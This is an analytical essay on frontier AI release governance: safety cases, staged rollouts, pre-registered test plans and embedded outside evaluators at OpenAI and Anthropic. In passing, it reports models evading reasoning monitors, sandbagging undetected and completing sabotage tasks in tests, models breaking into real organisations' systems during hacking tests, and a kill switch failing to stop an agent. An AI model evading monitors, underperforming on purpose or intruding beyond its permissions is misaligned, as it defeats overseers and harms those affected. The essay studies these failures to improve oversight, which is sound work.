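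On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. OpenAI wants them to become full safety cases eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody planned for.

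Several senior people would review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the reviewers as a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would be a large change for unfinished tests, because the Safety Advisory Group can't force a delay. Under the proposal, a single reviewer could delay the run by refusing to sign until a result arrives.

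It is less clear how independent the reviewers would be. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Three vetoes protect less if two of the holders report to someone who needs the run to go ahead. Who prepares the evidence is also disputed. OpenAI disputes the report that it dissolved its preparedness team and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

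thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the people with a veto, so that the power doesn't sit at one level of management. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but worries about any method that works through a list of known dangers, since a very capable model may do something that isn't on the list. He also thinks that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

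A safety case can also fail if its author changes a claim to fit the tests that are finished. Suppose the claim is "this model gives novices no real help in the laboratory" and the novice study is late. The author can replace it with "this model scores below the danger line on biology questions", which the finished tests support. Nothing in the document is then false or missing, but it no longer covers the danger the company set out to rule out. A reviewer would notice only by comparing the claims with an earlier draft. Committing to the top-level claims before testing starts would help, and so would letting outside testers choose how to challenge those claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo has begun work of this type inside OpenAI and will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

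The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it does not extend to internal or external deployment. A company could therefore comply fully and still sign off a release early.

### GPT-6 Astra's phased rollout

GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a developer letting a model advance in stages before all the evidence was available. The dates and findings come from OpenAI.

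| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What was still missing | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Early tests too strong to rule out the Critical level for hacking | A firm rating, tests by outsiders | Internal work on Astra stopped unless it met stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Some training and tests met the new controls | Enough evidence of alignment for the largest training run | That run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued |
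| 28 August | New requirements for the large run in place | Clearance for some experimental runs | Large run restarted, some smaller runs still held |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical; safeguards judged sufficient for release | Results of a new round of attacks on the safeguards | Advanced hacking work only for a small group of testers |
| 3 September | New attack rounds done; better behaviour in tests, but better at evading monitors | How far the evasion goes | Businesses first; monitoring of all outside use with tools |

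The step on 7 August matters most for early sign-off. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had only expert opinions and a few days of test results. It stopped work that lacked the stricter controls because it couldn't rule out that Astra was dangerous.

OpenAI used the following weeks for more testing. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser. If OpenAI had launched Astra in early August, it would have done so before concluding that the model was Critical.

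On 1 September, while its latest round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Two days later, it said those rounds were done and released the model. OpenAI hasn't published the date of the formal sign-off, so the approval may have come before or after the last results.

The restriction on hacking matched the missing evidence well. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards must still catch the remaining one in twelve or so. Limiting advanced work to a small group of testers reduces the number of people who can look for ways around the safeguards. The first customers in the wider release were businesses, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's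 *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Limited access did less to address the other gap. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI relied here on monitoring, the same kind of protection that Astra could evade in those tests. The company had some answers to this concern: the model evaded the monitors mainly when told to, it was less likely than Sol to break security rules in ordinary tests, and the monitoring checks what a model does as well as what it writes. Even so, choosing businesses as the first customers does not address the risk of a model that hides its intentions, and a business may well give it more tools than a member of the public would.

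The phases were also short. The overview published on launch day already calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI has "ever broadly deployed". OpenAI had promised that the testers' access would widen to Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, but neither September announcement identifies a result that was required first. From the outside, the rollout looks more like a planned sequence than a series of gates that depended on evidence.

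### What a limited stage can reveal

Limited access also produces new evidence about the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something destructive in one session in 10,000. If 50 partners each run 40 sessions a day for 15 working days, their 30,000 sessions would produce three incidents on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A public release with a million sessions a day would produce about 100 incidents on the first day. Limited access would probably reveal the problem with a thirtieth or less of the damage a public release would cause.

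That holds only if somebody records and reads the sessions, and if the partners use the model roughly as the public will. It also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. For a model that could help build a weapon, one bad user among the 50 might be enough, so vetting users matters more than limiting how many there are.

People who have watched OpenAI disagree about learning from a model's use after release. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team of testers will elicit from a model what internet users will after release, so danger thresholds should include a margin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, calls the company's habit of releasing in steps and fixing what goes wrong reactive, and says it practically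 guarantees failures. His criticism applies much less to a limited release that follows testing than to one that replaces it.

### Holding by default, minimum periods and reopened tests

A company can also keep a single gate but make delay the default when planned tests are unfinished on the release date. The company then holds the model until someone with authority either receives the results or writes down why they aren't needed, so nobody has to argue for a delay just before launch.

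OpenAI applies this default on a small scale by stopping work when information is missing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from the system monitoring a model's activity is false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains. The September guidelines would also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time. OpenAI accepts this default even though it estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. But pausing a training run for an afternoon is much easier than moving a launch that customers expect, so the rule for alerts is poor evidence that a company would keep to the same rule for releases.

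A hold by default fails if the chief executive waives it at every launch, because models are then released on the planned date whether or not the safety tests are finished. A company could publish its number of waivers, without revealing any secrets, to show whether this is happening.

A minimum test period sets how long testers must have before anyone may sign off on a release. It protects slow tests from schedules made without consulting the testers. The period needs a clear starting point, preferably the day testers get working access to the version intended for release. Otherwise, they can lose half of it to broken connections and old checkpoints. The main weakness of a minimum is that it tends to become the standard. A developer with a 20-day rule may plan for exactly 20 days, whatever the model, and fill them with tests that are easy to finish.

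Under the third rule, a company that changes the model after testing must rerun the tests it named in advance for that type of change. More science training would require rerunning the biology tests, and adding a new web browser would require rerunning the test for hidden instructions in web pages.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework required new tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better methods. Another commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, supports the short interval. It cites research in which models gained the ability to learn from examples in their instructions over a five-fold increase in compute. A dangerous change might well occur over a three-fold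 increase or less, so a developer with a wider interval could miss it.

A trigger based on compute has since become less useful. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that models now sometimes improve without a major new training run. New tools can also make a model more dangerous. The trigger therefore has to include changes in training, tools and test scores.

It also matters which earlier version the company compares each update with. Suppose that a 10% rise in a hacking score triggers the slow tests again, and that each of five updates raises the score by 8%. If the company compares each update with the one before it, none reaches the limit, even though the score rises by 47% in total (1.08⁵ = 1.47). Comparing each update with the last version that had the full tests would trigger them again at the second update.

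Rules that reopen safety tests whenever the model changes give engineers who find a safety problem in the last week a reason to leave it alone, because fixing it also changes the model. A company could weaken this incentive by reopening only a few quick tests for a narrow fix, but that would give everyone a reason to describe their change as narrow.

### Approval that lapses

Conditional sign-off allows a release while a test is unfinished, but makes finishing the test a condition of the approval. For each missing test, the record would list which version it uses, who is responsible, when the result is due, what restrictions apply until then, and which result would reverse the decision. If the due date passes without a result, the approval ends and the model goes back to the previous stage.

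Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy contains such a rule. The closest existing practice is accelerated approval of drugs, where overdue confirmatory trials show the main danger, that tests left until after approval may run late. A developer could adopt the US remedy and refuse conditional sign-off if any outstanding test hasn't started.

Conditional approval needs a believable threat that it will lapse if the conditions aren't met. A later article by IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, so enforcing a lapse looks technically possible for a model on the company's own computers. It isn't guaranteed, because Robinson's criticisms include an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Conditional sign-off makes no sense for a model whose weights the company has published,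 because nobody can recall the copies.

Ending access completely is also so drastic that executives would probably grant an extension instead. Returning to the previous stage is milder and therefore more credible. Someone other than the person who first signed should approve any extension, with a published reason, or the deadline will be extended every time.

### One late study under three rules

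The novice study in the six-week example shows how the rules differ. Suppose recruitment is late, but the study can run from 6 to 17 July, with results due on 24 July, two weeks after the planned release.

| Date | One gate, proceeds on the date | One gate, holds by default | Staged gates with conditional sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Study cancelled | Launch moved to 27 July | Study continues; recruitment must finish before limited access |
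| 10 July | Everyone gets the model | Nobody outside gets it | Fifty vetted partners get it, with detailed laboratory help blocked |
| 24 July | No result | Result arrives | Result arrives |
| 27 July | Public for 17 days | General release if the result is good | General release if the result is good |
| 31 July | No effect | No effect | Partners lose access if the result is still missing |

Under either of the last two rules, a bad result on 24 July would lead to more safeguards, and the public would not be exposed in the meantime. Under the first rule, the company would not learn of the problem from the study. The staged version delays public access by the same 17 days as the hold but does not delay the partners. It works because the restriction matches the missing test. Blocking the web browser instead would have looked just as cautious but would not have protected anyone from the danger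 being studied.

Now suppose the study slips again, to 14 August. With a hold, the launch moves again and the company loses more sales. With staged gates, 50 businesses that have spent three weeks building on the model face losing access to it on 31 July.

### The pressure on each gate

Critics can fairly object that each of the four gates adds a deadline. Early gates do have an advantage, because no customers are waiting and no announcement has been scheduled. But internal use has also become urgent. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its computing power used to write internal code with AI. When OpenAI withdrew its misbehaving model in the spring, an employee praised the company for doing so "at expense to internal acceleration". Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview lasted only 24 hours, even though no public launch was in sight.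 Extra gates are likely to help only if each has its own default and testing time, and if a delay at one postpones all the later ones.

Early stages could also become formalities, though a gate that has always opened doesn't prove this. If a gate has opened 20 times out of 20, the true rate of refusal could still be as high as about 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 5%. Better evidence is whether a review has ever changed anything, for example by denying staff a tool or requiring a test to be repeated. OpenAI withdrew a model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its leaders do sometimes say no, though both decisions followed bad results.

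Customers with limited access are a more serious problem, because they want the next stage, and so do their competitors who were left out. Rivalry between developers also affects the limited stage. *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that OpenAI began sending GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to selected defenders in April, after Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview. A company can weaken this pressure by announcing what evidence it needs before the next stage, without setting a date. Partners then at least have a reason to want the tests finished. Partners are also useful because they may report faults that the developer would rather not hear about.

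Delaying access does harm, and in cybersecurity that harm can fall on the people the gate is meant to protect. Defenders need time to find flaws before attackers get a similar model from somebody else. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately wanted and would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. Staged gates answer much of this objection by giving defenders access first, which a single gate can't do. Early access helps defenders less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

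Delays also burden developers. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. A company that can delay training that long can probably also wait 17 days for a laboratory study.

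## Separating the test report from the release decision

Better gates can improve a release decision without improving what outsiders learn about it. The company in the six-week example could hold its model until 27 July, read the novice study, decide that a bad result was tolerable, and leave the study out of the system card. Evaluation-independent reporting is meant to prevent this by ensuring that what test reports contain, when they come out and who writes them don't depend on the release decision.

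Separating the test report from the release decision requires four things. The people who write the report shouldn't want the launch or answer to anyone who does. Their income shouldn't depend on what they write. Nobody with a stake in the launch should be able to delay or edit the report, except to remove material that is clearly confidential or dangerous to publish. And the report should be published even if the company never releases the model. Otherwise, a company that holds back a model because it behaves badly can withhold some of its most informative test results.

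An ordinary system card has none of these separations. The developer writes it, pays for it and edits it, and usually publishes it only when it releases the model. The developer may still report honestly, as Anthropic has in several of its cards, but readers have to take that on trust. The four separations don't give anyone a veto over the launch, so a company could adopt them all and still sign off early, though readers would then have a good chance of finding out.

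### Plans written before the results

The easiest measure to adopt is a test plan written before testing starts. The developer writes down which tests it will run, on which version, with how many attempts and which tools, and what score would count as an alarm. It gives a dated copy to somebody who can't alter it. Testers may change the plan later if they record the date and the reason, which addresses most of the Frontier Model Forum's concern about flaws that only show up during testing. The final report then lists every test in the plan and what happened to it. For the invented company, one line would be "novice study: cancelled 29 June, recruitment late".

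If a detailed plan for biological tests could help an attacker, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string calculated from the file. An auditor who later sees the file can repeat the calculation, and the strings won't match if anyone has altered a word.

Nobody seems to have measured how such plans affect AI testing, but there are measurements from science. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before there are any results, and agrees to publish whatever the researchers find if they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

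The 96% is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if every hypothesis in the field were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support their hypotheses only 80% of the time. Some of the ordinary papers' success rate must come from researchers leaving failures unpublished or making choices after seeing the data.

That may not explain the whole 52-point gap, though. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people had begun to doubt. This accounts for only part of the difference, because about half of the registered reports on new questions also found no support for their hypotheses. The papers also weren't assigned to formats at random, so researchers may have saved their less likely hypotheses for registered reports, which get published even if the hypothesis fails.

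*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, two (8%) did. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers name their main outcome in advance, opened in 2000. Registration became compulsory in steps, so that year only roughly marks the start of the rule.

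Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without a registered plan, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one, and the success rate would have stayed at around half. This is fairly good evidence of how registration works, but standard treatment for heart disease had also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to do better, and the institute may have moved on to harder questions. The 8% is also imprecise because the later group had only 25 trials.

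Researchers in both fields hoped for a positive result, while an AI developer usually hopes a safety test will find no problems. If fixed plans work the same way in AI testing, they should lead developers to report more failures, but the studies' percentages don't apply there. Neither study shows that a fixed plan gets more tests finished, and a plan does little good unless somebody compares it with the report.

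### Results with and without safeguards

A fixed plan doesn't help if it calls for a flattering test. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results for every dangerous ability from two versions of the model, one that refuses nothing and one with the safeguards on. The first results show roughly what an attacker could get by stealing the model or breaking its safeguards, and comparing them with the second shows how much the safeguards stop.

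Bowen and colleagues' case study covers four models from 2024. As outsiders, they couldn't get the unprotected versions, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models rarely refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone trying to make a weapon might send, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

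| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the middle column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous. One who saw only the last column would think o1 similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 has much more knowledge and its theft would be far worse.

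Release decisions depend heavily on where the threshold is set. If 60% on the chemistry questions is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and o1 can be released only behind an interface the company controls. If 80% is acceptable, all four might be releasable. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the paper, calls these thresholds arbitrary. With 39 requests, the margin of error puts GPT-4o's 50% between about a third and two thirds, which is still clearly above the others.

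They also surveyed what companies had published by early 2025. OpenAI reported results for both protected and unprotected versions of o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't define the term or give results for the protected version. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Meta summarized its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one sentence.

A developer might argue that if a model can't help make a weapon even without safeguards, there is little reason to test the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results show whether the safeguards will hold on the next, more capable model. This is a good reason to test the safeguards at some point, but a weak one for delaying the current release. Bowen and colleagues concede that building a version of the model that refuses nothing creates something new to steal, and that their proposal does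 little about models that deceive their developers.

The FAR.AI team chose its own questions and did not need permission to publish, but it had to wait until the models were on sale and could only estimate what the models would do without safeguards.

### Outside testers who can publish

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and what the public learns depends on the terms of that cooperation. The most useful term is the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR used this right in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the level of risk.

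An outsider who sees the private version of a report can also tell readers how it differs from the public one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers of the public version would have been surer than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two, although the public sentence was true and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

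The right to publish is of little use to a tester who doesn't have enough access to reach a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, as setting "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever property the tester is examining. They point out that it doesn't specify which kind of access a tester needs in which situation.

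Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access to fill that gap. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update. For a big jump in ability, testers should also get substantial information about the model and a partial view of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Full access may be appropriate where a release decision depends on the results. Under this scheme, the tests behind a sign-off need full access, but testers often get only black-box access before a launch. A shared minimum would at least give testers a standard reason to turn down a job. Apollo relied on its own judgement when it did so with Claude Opus 4.6.

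### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research had been arguing for this. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that an outsider can't examine those procedures by sending the model questions.

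Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

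Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

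OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and thezvi quotes the terms. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

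METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire looks to thezvi more like a contractor than an assessor. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

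| Arrangement | Who writes | Who pays | Who may delay or edit | Needs a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system card | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio | Not stated | Anthropic must approve publication | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic | Fewer rights than METR | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR's donors | Anthropic may redact but not veto | No |
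| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Not stated | OpenAI may ask for redactions and must confirm staff remarks | No |

### What the first embedded report left out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it would have without AI. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

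METR was allowed to say all this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, which is more than they can usually learn from a system card. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so they depend entirely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

METR also writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post. That sounds much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. The wording of the redaction clause probably matters more than the number of desks, whether the two descriptions refer to different agreements or Anthropic had a broad right and used it for one purpose.

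Redaction can be lighter than this. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. The study also covered a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, rather than a product. This achieves the last of the four separations almost automatically, because the report's publication doesn't depend on a launch.

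Embedded evaluators also rely on staff who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who have heard both accounts may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help a little.

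### Investigations after something has gone wrong

An investigation starts from an incident, so it has no launch date to meet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured hacking tests. Anthropic then agreed to let METR investigate and gave it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

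The arrangement led to a discovery before METR had published anything. Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling records for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Having to give METR the records evidently made Anthropic look again, though it might eventually have found the missed set anyway.

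Haste can make a report less accurate even without a launch, as the same episode shows. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had reasoned that they were inside a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early work. METR accepts a similar trade-off. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A quick report does little damage if it is labeled preliminary and a fuller one follows.

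One of the four models was an internal research model, so a system card might never have covered it. Anthropic is now setting up a regular process, separate from system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. If the criteria leave the timing to Anthropic's judgement, they could repeat the ambiguity in its 30-day rule.

### Money, secrets and late reports

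Even a tester who takes no fee depends on being invited back. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. For-profit testers and consultancies have more to lose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers some evidence that payment matters. It reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then cut their pollution.

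The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in funding. AI developers could pay into a similar fund that assigns the testers. But far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure smoke, and a second tester can repeat a measurement only with access to the same model.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the information that best reveals a risk is sometimes what a rival would most like to have. Testers can also leak information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR's team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who cooperate with Anthropic on other projects, and Anthropic withholds model designs partly because evaluators may work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs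 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

These precautions make it harder for readers to judge whether testing was complete. Readers need to know when the tests took place, but METR (2026) puts the timing of its tests on unreleased models in its most restricted category.

Developers may also avoid tests that could produce bad findings. If a company publishes 40 bad findings and its rival publishes four, the more candid company will probably get the worse headlines, and its managers may approve fewer tests next time. Publishing a list of omitted tests weakens this incentive because readers can also see what the company didn't test. This works only if competitors have to publish such lists too, since a company that volunteers one alone looks careless beside a rival that says nothing. A common minimum set of tests would help for the same reason.

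An independent report that arrives after a launch can't change the decision to launch. METR's review of the February risk report appeared on 8 May, and Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months, during which OpenAI could easily release another model. A late report can still help if the company can restrict or withdraw the model and someone there has to act on the finding. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

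A late report can still influence an earlier decision if the person signing knows it is coming. Suppose the head of research in the six-week example had known that an outside tester would publish the original plan in September, with the cancelled study and the 2,600 unread records marked on it. She might still have signed on 9 July, but she would have had a reason to put both facts in the system card herself, and perhaps to ask on 29 June whether the study could wait two weeks.
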